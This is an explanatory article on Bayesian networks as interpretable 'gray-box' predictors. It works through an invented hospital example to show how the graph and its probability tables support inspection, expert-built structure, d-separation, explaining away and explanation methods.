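# Bayesian networks as gray-box predictors: inspection, expert structure, what-if queries and missing data

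## How a Bayesian network represents a problem and makes a prediction

A Bayesian network is a statistical model that represents variables and their dependencies as a graph. Arrows join variables that influence one another directly, and each variable has a table of probabilities. A computer can use the graph and tables to calculate how likely any variable is to take a given value, based on whatever the user knows about the others. Researchers have built such networks to diagnose heart defects in newborns, trace faults in complex equipment and, more recently, predict which COVID-19 patients will die.

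Many other methods, some of them simpler, can predict a patient's risk, so the case for Bayesian networks rests on what else they offer. Advocates claim that users can inspect the model, experts can shape it, and it can answer what-if questions and still work when some inputs are missing. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, makes versions of the last three claims on his opening pages. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, makes the first central to its case for using the networks in intensive care. All four claimed advantages depend on the same fairly simple mechanism.

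### The graph and its tables

The numbers in a Bayesian network are conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A among the cases where B holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose 20 patients in every 100 are severely ill and 16 of those 20 receive a certain drug. The probability of receiving the drug given severe illness is 16/20, or 0.8. The probability of severe illness given the drug has a different denominator, the number of patients who received the drug. If 24 in every 100 did, the probability is 16/24, or about 0.67.

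The graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which means its arrows never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and its children are the variables its arrows point to. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. If a variable has no parents, its table gives only the probability of each value.

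As an example, a network for an invented hospital has four variables, each with two values: whether the patient is severely ill (S), whether the patient receives the drug (T, for treatment), whether a lab result is high (L), and whether the patient dies (Y). Doctors mostly give the drug to the severely ill, so there is an arrow from S to T. Severe illness also makes a high lab result (S to L) and death (S to Y) more likely, while the drug lowers the risk of death (T to Y).

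| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness (S) | none | 0.2 |
| Drug (T) | S | 0.8 if severe, 0.1 if not |
| High lab result (L) | S | 0.9 if severe, 0.2 if not |
| Death (Y) | S and T | severe: 0.50 without the drug, 0.30 with it; not severe: 0.05 without, 0.03 with |

The probability of "no" is whatever remains up to 1, so nine numbers describe the whole network.

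Those nine numbers fix the probability of every possible combination of values, which statisticians call the joint distribution. The rule is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(X1, ..., Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × ... × P(Xn | parents of Xn)

For the hospital, the joint probability is P(S, T, L, Y) = P(S) × P(T | S) × P(L | S) × P(Y | S, T). The chance that the next patient is severely ill, gets the drug, has a high lab result and dies is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.0432.

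Why should a product of small tables be enough? Any joint distribution over these four variables, in any hospital, splits up by the chain rule of probability:

P(S) × P(T | S) × P(L | S, T) × P(Y | S, T, L)

This version requires no assumptions, and it needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers. A full table of all 16 combinations also needs 15, since the last entry follows from the rest. The graph reduces this count by leaving out arrows. It has no arrow from T to L, which means assuming that the drug makes no difference to the lab result among patients of equal severity, so P(L | S, T) shrinks to P(L | S). It also has no arrow from L to Y, which means assuming that the lab result gives no further information about the risk of death once the doctor knows the severity and the treatment. The count drops to 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9.

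Assumptions of this kind are called conditional independences. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them adds nothing about the other. These assumptions can be false. If a drug directly lowered the lab value, for example, the first assumption would fail, and the nine numbers would describe the hospital wrongly however carefully they were measured.

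Saving six numbers matters little, but the full table doubles with every yes/no variable, and at 20 variables it has more than a million entries. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues developed a network called CHILD with the Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London to diagnose "blue" babies, newborns whose blood carries too little oxygen (*Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, 1993). CHILD has 20 variables, several with more than two values, and more than a billion possible combinations. Because many arrows are missing, its tables required only 230 numbers.

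The saving also depends on the order in which the builder takes the variables. Suppose the builder reverses the hospital example, starting with death, then the lab result, the drug and severity. A high lab result is more common among patients who die, so death needs an arrow to the lab result. The drug then depends on both of those, and severity on all three. The resulting network is still correct for the same hospital, but it has every possible arrow and 15 numbers to fill in. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, noted that a tree in one ordering can become a complete graph when the order is reversed. He argued that people still tend to draw similar graphs because they order things by cause and effect. Heckerman advises drawing arrows from causes to their immediate effects, and says the factorization will then hold in almost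 all cases.

### From the tables to a prediction

If the doctor already knows the severity and the treatment, they can look up the risk of death, which is 30% for a severely ill patient on the drug. If some of the parents are unknown, you calculate the risk for every combination of values the unknown variables could take, weight each risk by the probability of that combination, and add up the results.

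The first case is a patient about whom the doctor knows nothing. The lab result can be left out of the calculation because its two probabilities add up to 1 at every level of severity. That leaves four kinds of patient.

| Severe? | Drug? | Share of all patients | Risk of death | Share who are of this kind and die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.0480 |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.0200 |
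| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.0024 |
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.0360 |

The last column adds up to 0.1064, so the risk of death is 10.6%. The table also gives the risk at each level of severity, averaged over patients who do and don't get the drug. For the severely ill it is (0.0480 + 0.0200) / 0.2 = 0.34, and for everyone else it is (0.0024 + 0.0360) / 0.8 = 0.048.

Now the lab result comes back high. This is evidence, the term for the values that someone has observed for the case in hand, and computing probabilities in the light of it is called conditioning. Severely ill patients with a high result make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all patients, and less ill patients with a high result make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Together that is 0.34 of all patients (the match with the 0.34 above is a coincidence). The probability that this patient is severely ill is therefore 0.18 / 0.34,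 or about 0.53, up from 0.2. Getting from "how often do severe patients have high results?" to "how often are patients with high results severe?" in this way is Bayes' theorem, which gives the networks their name. The risk of death follows:

0.529 × 0.34 + 0.471 × 0.048 = 0.203, or 20.3%

A normal result has the opposite effect. Of all patients, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 are severely ill and have a normal result, while 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 are less ill and have a normal result. The probability of severe illness therefore falls to 0.02 / 0.66, or 3%, and the risk of death is 0.030 × 0.34 + 0.970 × 0.048 = 0.057, or 5.7%.

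The lab result has no arrow to death, but it nearly doubles the predicted risk in one case and nearly halves it in the other, entirely by shifting the probability of severe illness. Neither prediction requires observing the severity or knowing whether the patient was on the drug.

CHILD works the same way on a larger scale. One of its six diseases is pulmonary atresia with intact ventricular septum, a defect that closes the normal route from the heart to the lungs. Its starting probability is 22%. The expert judged that an enlarged left ventricle appears on the heart trace in 90% of babies with this defect and in at most 10% of babies with any of the other diseases. The expert also judged that a telephone report misses the sign 10% of the time and wrongly reports it 5% of the time. A positive report raises the probability of the defect to 64%. Two more findings, a chest X-ray showing too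 little blood in the lungs and low oxygen in the lower body, raise it to 76%.

Adding up every combination soon becomes impractical. For a single question about CHILD, Spiegelhalter and colleagues put the full sum at about 11 million combinations per disease. In practice, programs use the missing arrows to break the sum into small pieces and get the same answer.

### Origins in expert systems

Pearl and others developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s for expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment in a narrow field. Most such programs consisted of if-then rules, and their designers doubted that probability could handle the uncertainty in them. Using probability seemed to require either an enormous joint probability table or the crude assumption that all of a patient's findings are independent once the disease is known.

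MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing meningitis and blood infections, used certainty factors. Each rule had a number between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence should change belief in the conclusion, and simple formulas combined the numbers. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, illustrates a problem with this method using a burglar alarm. Two neighbours call Mr. Holmes to say that his alarm is ringing. He then remembers that earthquakes can set it off, and hears on the radio that there has been one. This should make a burglary seem less likely. Under the rules, however, the newscast raises belief in an earthquake, which raises belief in the alarm, which raises belief in a burglary. The rules can't take into account why someone believes that the alarm rang.

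Heckerman also draws the story as a Bayesian network, with arrows from burglary and earthquake to the alarm and from the alarm to the calls. With his tables, the probability of a burglary starts at 0.01%, rises to 0.16% after the two calls, and falls to about 0.06% after the newscast. The two methods agree quite closely before the newscast. When converted into odds, the certainty factor for the two calls corresponds to a roughly seventeenfold increase, and the network gives a sixteenfold one. The rules fail once the newscast gives the alarm a second competing cause.

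Judea Pearl developed the general method in several steps. In a short 1982 paper, *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, he argued against the ad hoc rules then in use and showed how to update probabilities exactly in a tree, where each variable has at most one parent. In *Bayesian Networks* (1985), he used the present name and allowed several parents, and in a long 1986 paper he set out the theory in detail. Heckerman credits several people with arriving at the idea independently, the earliest being the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. Older papers often use "belief network" or "causal network" for the same thing.

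### Where the arrows and the numbers come from

Someone has to supply a network's structure, which is the set of arrows, and its parameters, which are the numbers in the tables. In the early expert systems, specialists supplied both, which could take a great deal of work. PATHFINDER, a system for diagnosing lymph node diseases, required more than 75,000 probabilities, all estimated by experts.

Experts find it easier to draw a network's arrows than to supply its probabilities. Pearl observed that people who hesitate to put a number on a probability can usually say whether one thing bears on another. Heckerman reports that physicians would rather estimate how often a disease produces a symptom than how often a symptom indicates the disease. This preference makes sense because the first kind of estimate is more stable. In the hospital example, the 0.9 chance of a high lab result in severe illness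 is a property of the illness, while the 53% chance of severe illness after a high result also depends on how common severe illness is among the hospital's patients.

Scutari (2019) recounts in *Bayesian Network Models for Incomplete and Dynamic Data* that the limits of interviewing experts had become clear by the end of the 1990s. Many problems were too complex for anyone to spell out, and large data sets were becoming available, so researchers turned to learning the networks from data. They first search for the graph that best fits the records, then estimate the probabilities for that graph. The search is hard because the number of possible graphs grows very rapidly as variables are added. Estimating the probabilities is easy when the records are complete. For example, the risk of death for severely ill patients without the drug is estimated as the fraction of those patients who died.

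In practice, people combine expert knowledge and data to build a network. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) takes its graph of symptoms, diagnoses and treatments from an expert and fits the probability tables to simulated patient records. In *Bayesian networks for predicting clinical outcomes in COVID-19 patients* (2026), algorithms proposed the arrows from data, and clinicians then removed the ones that made no biological sense. *Choosing the right treatment* (2024) lists data, experts and the medical literature as sources for the tables.

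A single probability can also combine expert opinion with data. The usual method treats the expert's opinion as if it came from earlier patients. Suppose a doctor puts the risk of death for severely ill patients without the drug at 0.40, and is about as confident as if she had seen ten such patients, four of whom died. The hospital has records of 40 more, 21 of whom died. The combined estimate is (4 + 21) / (10 + 40) = 0.50, the figure in the table. With 4,000 patients on record, her opinion would barely change the estimate, and with none, the estimate would be her 0.40.

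### Judging the predictions

A network's predictions need checking against what happens to patients, whatever the source of its arrows and numbers, and two measures are common. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should die.

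A model can rank patients well and still give them badly wrong probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the ranking of the women stays the same, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would seem to be at negligible risk. Conversely, predicting 10.6% for every patient in the invented hospital gives exactly the right average but an AUC of 0.5.

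Given only the lab result, the hospital network predicts a risk of death of either 20.3% or 5.7%. Its AUC is a modest 0.67 (counting ties as half), and its calibration is perfect as long as its tables match the hospital. Suppose another hospital adopts the network, but 40% of its patients are severely ill instead of 20%. The AUC barely changes, rising to 0.68, but 26.7% of patients with a high result now die, compared with the predicted 20.3%. Checking only the AUC would miss this problem. If the hospitals are otherwise the same, changing one number, the 0.2 in the table for severe illness, to 0.4 corrects the predictions.

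## What "gray box" means and whether a Bayesian network is one

Engineers and machine-learning researchers both call models white, gray or black boxes, but they use different criteria. Engineers usually classify a model by where it comes from. A white box comes from known principles, a black box comes from fitting a flexible formula to data, and a gray box uses both. Interpretability researchers classify a model by how much of it a person can follow. The same Bayesian network can therefore be closer to a black box by one criterion and closer to a white box by the other.

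### Where a model comes from

The engineering sense of "gray box" is common in system identification, which builds mathematical models of changing systems, such as aircraft or industrial plants, from measurements. In *Perspectives on System Identification*, Ljung describes a white box as a model made by writing down all the known physical relationships, and a black box as a flexible surface fitted to the data. He names several shades of gray between them, including "off-white" and "slate-grey". An off-white model has the same equations as a white one, but the engineer uses data to estimate the numbers in them that are uncertain. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) adds "pit-black" models, which predict directly from the recorded measurements, for example by finding the most similar past case.

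One of Ljung's examples is a heater in a tank of water. A linear model that predicts the water's temperature from the heater's voltage will fail, because the water is warmed by the heater's power, which rises with the square of the voltage. An engineer who remembers this can square the voltage before fitting the linear model. Ljung calls this smoke-grey modeling and says it should require only high-school physics and no more than ten minutes.

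Knowledge of this kind helps because it narrows the set of models considered. A wide set probably contains something close to the truth, but it also makes it easier to fit random quirks of the data. In the hospital network, about 40 of 1,000 patients are severely ill and don't get the drug. About 36 of them have a high lab result and 4 a normal one. A network with every possible arrow would have to estimate the risk of death for those 4 patients separately, and one death more or less would move the estimate by 25 percentage points. Leaving out the arrow from the lab result to death pools all 40, so one death moves the estimate by only 2.5 points. If the lab result does matter, however, the pooled estimate is wrong for both groups.

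Judged by where its parts came from, PATHFINDER was about as close to a white box as a Bayesian network can get, since experts supplied both its arrows and its numbers. It was still less secure than a model built on physics, because it relied on specialists' opinions rather than natural laws. At the other end are networks that get both their arrows and their numbers from data. Expert-drawn arrows and arrows learned from data are both common. *Applied Bayesian Networks Rely on Expert Knowledge and Scarce Data Sharing* (2026), a review of 3,661 papers from 2020 to 2025, found that 49% relied on expert knowledge alone for the arrows and 7.5% combined it with an algorithm. The other 44% or so used no expert knowledge for the arrows.

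### How much a person can follow

In the second sense, the model's origin doesn't matter. The influential *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or is proprietary. Even the nine-number hospital network would be a black box to patients if the hospital kept it secret.

The two senses often conflict. A large physics simulation is white by origin, but its own engineers may be unable to explain a particular result. A small decision tree, which is a chain of yes/no questions, is black by origin but easy to read. Boos, Mälzer and colleagues (2025), in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, propose to deal with this by giving models two coordinates. One axis shows whether the model owes more to prior knowledge or to fitting, and the other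 shows how complex it is. This produces four regions, two of them gray:

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly from knowledge** | White: Hooke's law, by which a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it | "Human-grey": the finite element method, which simulates an object by dividing it into many small pieces |
| **Mostly from fitting** | "Data-grey": decision trees | Black: deep neural networks |

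The scheme explains why people who agree about the facts can disagree about the term "gray box". Its axes overlap, though, because Boos and colleagues also describe the knowledge axis as a measure of interpretability, and the complexity axis already runs from easy to hard to understand. A Bayesian network is also hard to place on the knowledge axis. Its arrows may come entirely from an expert and its parameters entirely from data, and placing it halfway up would hide that they come from different sources.

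### Three levels of transparency

"How much a person can follow" is vague. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three levels of transparency that researchers still use. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. The hospital network qualifies because its predictions take only a few lines of arithmetic.

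Decomposability means that each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton warns that numbers can seem clearer than they are. For example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The entries in a Bayesian network depend less on which other variables are included. The 0.9 in the hospital's table is the share of severely ill patients who have a high lab result, and adding variables to the graph doesn't change that meaning unless the lab result gets a new parent.

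Lipton's last level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the procedure that trains the model. For linear models, training provably reaches a single best solution. A Bayesian network with fixed arrows and complete records easily meets this standard, because training amounts to counting. Hill climbing, a common method for learning the arrows, adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time for as long as the fit improves, so it can stop at a graph that no single change would improve, even if a much better one exists. Mihaljević, Bielza and Larrañaga (2021), in *Bayesian networks for interpretable machine learning and optimization*, still call the learning transparent because it consists mostly of search and fitting distributions. People can understand each step of the search, but they have no guarantee that it will find the best graph.

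Some later papers use "algorithmic transparency" to mean something else. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) uses it mainly for the user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also defines it by the path from input to output. A Bayesian network meets this standard much more easily, since every exact prediction is a sum of products of table entries, however many entries are involved. This helps explain why *Greybox XAI* (2022) can describe Bayesian models as "always algorithmically transparent".

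### Four networks

A recent medical study comes close to the textbook case of an expert's graph with fitted tables. *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians* (Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to predict how long patients will survive after Gamma Knife treatment, which aims focused radiation at tumours in the brain. The network has ten variables, survival and nine factors, and was trained on data from 1,390 patients. The introduction describes its structure as purely knowledge-driven, but according to the methods section, a hill-climbing algorithm produced the first graph, an expert physician adjusted it, and four other physicians approved it. The network is a gray box by origin on either account, but the second gives data a larger role in building it.

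A person can follow this network only if it leaves out many of the possible arrows. Its ten variables fit easily on a page, and if the doctor knows all nine factors, the prediction takes at most a short calculation. But with too many arrows, the tables could still be a problem. If all nine factors were parents of survival and each had two values, the survival table would have 512 rows, with fewer than three training patients per row on average.

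A network of 40 yes/no variables, learned entirely from data with at most three parents per variable, has no more than 320 numbers. A person can look up and understand any one of them, so the network is decomposable. But if 30 of the variables are unknown, the full sum has about a billion terms. Nobody can check a prediction by hand, so the network is not simulatable.

The arrows of a learned network can also mislead. In the hospital example, you can reverse the arrow between severe illness and the lab result without changing any prediction. The new table for severe illness would hold the 53% and 3% that Bayes' theorem gave earlier. Both versions fit the records equally well, but a reader of the reversed one might conclude that lab results make people ill. Mihaljević and colleagues note that arrows without a causal meaning can confuse untrained users.

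Small data sets cause a further loss of meaning. Palacios, Barceló and Delgado (2022), in *Exploring the role of ecology and social organisation in agropastoral societies*, learned networks from records of 173 small farming societies, with 30 variables covering climate, terrain, food sources and social organization. To keep the tables small enough to fill, they merged categories such as tropical and boreal forest, so each entry is easy to read but describes a very mixed group.

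Naive Bayes, the simplest case, is a network with an arrow from the outcome to every input and no other arrows, so it treats the inputs as independent of each other once the outcome is known. Its calculation is easy to follow. Suppose the hospital used naive Bayes to predict death from the lab result and the drug. The overall risk of 10.6% corresponds to odds of 0.119. A high result is 2.13 times as common among patients who die as among survivors, and having received the drug is 2.23 times as common. Multiplying the odds by these two ratios gives odds of 0.57, or a 36% risk of death.

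The correct figure, from the original network, is 27%. Both the high result and the drug are signs of severe illness, and naive Bayes counts that evidence twice. It also makes the drug look dangerous, although the drug lowers the risk for every patient. So a completely simulatable model can still be wrong about the hospital.

Palacios and colleagues label naive Bayes a "black box" in a table of their models, but call the networks with learned arrows white boxes. Presumably this is because naive Bayes has the same structure for every data set, which shows nothing about how the inputs are related. Yet they introduce Bayesian networks with a naive Bayes example that they solve by hand, finding a 51% chance that a society with much agriculture at low elevation lives in a village. The 2021 survey *Explainable AI* lists the "Bayesian classifier" among transparent methods. Both labels are defensible,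 because a reader can follow the model's calculation but gains little insight into the world from it.

The last network has neural networks in place of its tables. This would make little difference in the hospital example, because a neural network that takes severity and drug and returns a risk of death has only four possible inputs. You can run all four and write the results as an ordinary table. With 20 yes/no parents the table would have more than a million rows, and if one parent were an X-ray image, no one could write it out. The arrows would still show which variables the risk depends on, but not how it depends on them. *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024) reports that such mixtures of deep neural networks and understandable theory are called "deep gray-box models".

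### The dispute over the label

Many authors assign the whole family of Bayesian networks to one category, such as white box or gray box. *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* lists them as white boxes, next to decision trees and linear regression, and reserves "gray-box" for combinations of white-box and black-box models. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) classifies them as transparent models, and Uchiyama and colleagues call their network "inherently interpretable". Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, argue that the probabilistic framework lets people explain the model, its reasoning and the evidence, but add that the methods for doing so are mostly ad hoc.

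Other authors make the label depend on size. Mihaljević and colleagues consider a Bayesian network simulatable only if it is "not excessively large". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* accepts that a Bayesian model can meet all three levels of transparency, but says that with too many variables it loses the first, and that with complex enough relationships only mathematical tools can analyze it. Oddly, the paper still concludes that such a model needs no post hoc explanation, a separate account of its output produced afterwards. A doctor who can't follow a network will want an explanation, whatever type of model it is. PATHFINDER provided one by showing how strongly each finding favored one diagnosis over another.

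Lipton's argument supports the second group. He says little about Bayesian methods, but he points out that a large enough linear model, rule list or decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same reasoning applies to Bayesian networks, and the four examples support it. Every Bayesian network has arrows and tables with a definite meaning, so display tools can show the model itself rather than an approximation of it. Whether someone can understand them depends on the network and the person.

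A working definition therefore has to cover both senses. A gray box is a model with some parts set by knowledge or open to view, and other parts fitted to data or hard to follow. A black box, or opaque predictor, is a model whose route from inputs to output a person cannot follow, such as a large tree ensemble or a neural network. Most Bayesian networks in use are gray boxes, although a very small one with expert-supplied numbers is nearly a white box. The gray-box definition also covers many regression models, since someone usually chose their inputs using knowledge of the subject. The case for using a Bayesian network therefore has to come from what people can do with its open parts, not from the label alone.

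## What the graph and its tables let a user inspect

Users can inspect a Bayesian network's arrows and its tables separately. Checking the arrows takes knowledge of the subject but no arithmetic. The missing arrows matter most, because a missing arrow is a claim of conditional independence that an expert can dispute. The hospital network has arrows between four of its six pairs of variables, but none between the drug and the lab result or between the lab result and death.

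Leaving out the arrow between the drug and the lab result means claiming that severity accounts for the whole connection between them. With or without the drug, 90% of the severely ill should have a high result, and 20% of everyone else should. The drug and the result are still related. With the hospital's numbers, 67% of patients on the drug have a high result, against 24% of the others, because doctors mostly give the drug to the severely ill.

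A pharmacologist might object that the drug lowers the lab value, and the hospital could check this in its records. Suppose the result was high for 120 of the 160 severely ill patients who received the drug (75%) and 36 of the 40 who did not (90%). The builder would then add an arrow from the drug to the lab result and split the table's entry for severe illness into two, 0.75 with the drug and 0.9 without. The prediction changes most for a patient on the drug with a normal result, whose risk of death rises from 8.4% to 13.4% because the drug may have produced that result.

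### Reading independence from the graph

Two variables without an arrow between them may still be connected through others. Pearl devised a test called d-separation that uses only the arrows to determine whether a given set of observations makes two variables independent. The user traces every path between the two variables, following arrows in either direction, and checks how the arrows meet at each variable along the way.

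| Pattern | Example | Middle variable not observed | Middle variable observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | smoking → lung cancer → abnormal X-ray | information passes | path blocked |
| Common cause | lab result ← severe illness → death | information passes | path blocked |
| Common effect | infection → blood marker ← injury | path blocked | information passes |

A path between two variables carries information only if no variable along it blocks it. If the observations leave every path blocked, the two variables are conditionally independent, whatever numbers the tables contain. If any path stays open, they are almost always dependent, although the numbers in the tables can happen to cancel the dependence.

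Two paths connect the lab result to death in the hospital network. One runs through severity alone (L ← S → Y), and the other through severity and then the drug (L ← S → T → Y). Severity is a common cause on both, so once the doctor knows it, the lab result adds no information about death. For example, a severely ill patient whose treatment the doctor doesn't know has a 34% risk of death whether the result is high or normal. Knowing only whether the patient got the drug blocks the longer path but leaves the shorter one open, so among patients on the drug the risk is still 27% after a high result and 8% after a normal one.

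The chain and the common cause match most people's intuition, but the common effect often doesn't. Suppose that 10% of patients have an infection and 10% independently have an injury, and that either can raise a blood marker. The marker is high in 5% of patients with neither condition, 80% of patients with only one and 95% of patients with both.

| Infection? | Injury? | Share of all patients | Chance of a high marker | Share who are of this kind and have a high marker |
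|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.0405 |
| yes | no | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.0720 |
| no | yes | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.0720 |
| yes | yes | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

Before the test, the probability of infection is 10% whether or not the patient is injured. A high marker occurs in 0.194 of patients, and 0.0720 + 0.0095 = 0.0815 of patients have both a high marker and an infection, so a high marker raises the probability of infection to 0.0815 / 0.194, or 42%. If the doctor then learns that the patient is injured, only the last two rows remain, and the probability of infection drops to 0.0095 / 0.0815, or 12%, because the injury already accounts for the marker. This effect is called explaining away, and it is also why the newscast about an earthquake should have made Mr. Holmes less worried about a burglary. Ruling out an injury instead raises the probability of infection to 64%.

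The path between two causes also opens if someone observes a consequence of their common effect rather than the effect itself. Suppose the doctor has only a telephone report of the marker, which misses a high value 10% of the time and wrongly reports one 5% of the time, the same error rates as the reports in CHILD. A positive report raises the probability of infection to 35%, and news of an injury again lowers it, to 12%.

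Explaining away can mislead anyone who studies only part of the data. A researcher whose records cover only patients with a high marker would find infection in 12% of the injured and 64% of the rest, and might conclude that injuries protect against infection. A user can spot this risk in the graph before collecting the data.

A variable's Markov blanket, which follows from d-separation, consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once these are known, no other variable in the network helps to predict it. The blanket of death is severity and the drug, and the blanket of the lab result is severity alone. In the marker example, the blanket of infection includes the injury, even though the two are independent, because the injury changes how strongly a high marker indicates infection. Each blanket implies a claim that an expert can challenge, such as that age adds nothing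 to the prediction of death once severity and treatment are known. The claim applies only when the whole blanket is known. Earlier, a high lab result nearly doubled the predicted risk of death because severity had not been observed.

### Checking and correcting one number

Users can check each entry in a table against records or experience. The 0.2 in the lab result's table is the share of less ill patients who have a high result. Suppose a laboratory doctor thinks this share is too large, and the records show that only 80 of 800 such patients had a high result. The user replaces 0.2 with 0.1 and keeps the other eight numbers. The predicted risk of death after a high result rises from 20.3% to 25.0%, because a smaller share of high results now comes from less ill patients.

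Some table entries need more checking than others. If the doctor had instead lowered the 0.9 for severely ill patients by the same amount, to 0.8, the prediction would have fallen only from 20.3% to 19.4%. Changing entries one at a time like this is called sensitivity analysis. As Derks and de Waal explain, some probabilities hardly influence a decision while others have a large effect, so an expert with limited time can check the influential ones first.

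An entry is harder to check when one of its variables isn't recorded. If the hospital had no record of severity, nobody could count how many severely ill patients had high results, and the entry would rest on opinion or an indirect estimate. A doctor who takes "severe" to mean "needs a ventilator" might also call the 0.9 wrong when it is correct for the builder's definition.

### Kinds of explanation

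The tables alone don't explain why a particular patient's risk is 20.3%. Derks and de Waal sort the available explanations into four kinds. Three come from earlier reviews, and they add a fourth, explanation of decisions.

| What it explains | A question about the hospital | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model | What does the network assume about the lab result? | It depends directly only on severity |
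| The reasoning | Why did the risk of death rise to 20.3%? | The high result raised the probability of severe illness from 20% to 53% |
| The evidence | What best accounts for the high result? | Severe illness |
| The decision | Does the doctor know enough to act? | It depends on the threshold for acting and on what is still unknown |

Two common ways of explaining the evidence can disagree. One is to find the most probable explanation, which is the single most likely combination of values for all the unobserved variables. The other is to compute the probability of each variable's values separately. After a high lab result, the most probable explanation is that the patient isn't severely ill, isn't on the drug and survives, with a probability of 40%. The most likely combination that includes severe illness (on the drug, survives) has a probability of only 30%. Yet severe illness is more likely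 than not, at 53%, because its probability is spread over more combinations. A doctor who read only the most probable explanation would wrongly conclude that the patient probably isn't severely ill.

The most relevant explanation can instead leave variables out. It maximizes the generalized Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. For severe illness this is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, higher than for any other explanation of the high result.

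Derks and de Waal illustrate both methods with Asia, a well-known teaching network about lung disease. For a patient with shortness of breath, the most probable explanation includes smoking and bronchitis, but also whether the patient has recently visited Asia, which has little to do with the complaint. The most relevant explanation is bronchitis alone, which scores 6.1, while the next-best explanation scores less than 2.

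The same-decision probability helps explain a decision by giving the chance that learning some unknown fact would leave it unchanged. Suppose the hospital sends patients to intensive care if their risk of death exceeds 15%. A patient the doctor knows nothing about has a risk of 10.6% and stays on the ward. A high lab result, which has a 34% chance, would raise the risk to 20.3% and reverse the decision. The same-decision probability is therefore 66%, which suggests that the test is worth ordering. After a high result, there is only a 53% chance that learning the patient's severity would leave the new decision unchanged.

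### Finding the evidence that matters

A patient in an emergency department may have a dozen findings, and a useful explanation has to pick out the important ones. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, developed a method that does this automatically at three levels of detail. They designed it to give busy doctors a good explanation quickly rather than the most complete one.

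The program begins by removing each finding in turn, recalculating the prediction and measuring how far it moves. The measure is the Hellinger distance, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The measure of difference between predictions runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that do not overlap. It gives more weight to a change near certainty, such as from 0.90 to 0.91, than to the same change around 0.5. The program then lowers its threshold step by step until at least half of the findings count as important. It also notes whether each finding pushes the prediction in the same direction as the evidence as a whole or against it.

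A hospital patient who is on the drug and has a high lab result has a predicted risk of death of 27.3%, compared with 10.6% for a patient about whom the doctor knows nothing. Removing the lab result lowers the risk to 21.0%, a distance of 0.052 from the original prediction. Removing the drug lowers it to 20.3%, a distance of 0.059. Because one finding is already half of the two, the program stops lowering the threshold once the drug passes it. The first level of the explanation would therefore list only the drug as a reason for the increased risk, although removing the lab result changes the prediction almost as much.

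A doctor could reasonably find this alarming, since the drug is supposed to save lives. The second level shows the variables through which the evidence acts. These are the unobserved variables in the outcome's Markov blanket that lie on an open path from the evidence. Here the only one is severity, and the probability of severe illness has risen from 20% to 90%. The third level shows how each listed finding affects those variables, and in this case the drug points to severe illness. The doctor can see that the drug raises the predicted risk because it is a sign that a colleague thought the patient was very ill. The explanation covers only the change in the prediction, so the doctor has to look at the table for death to confirm that the drug itself lowers the risk.

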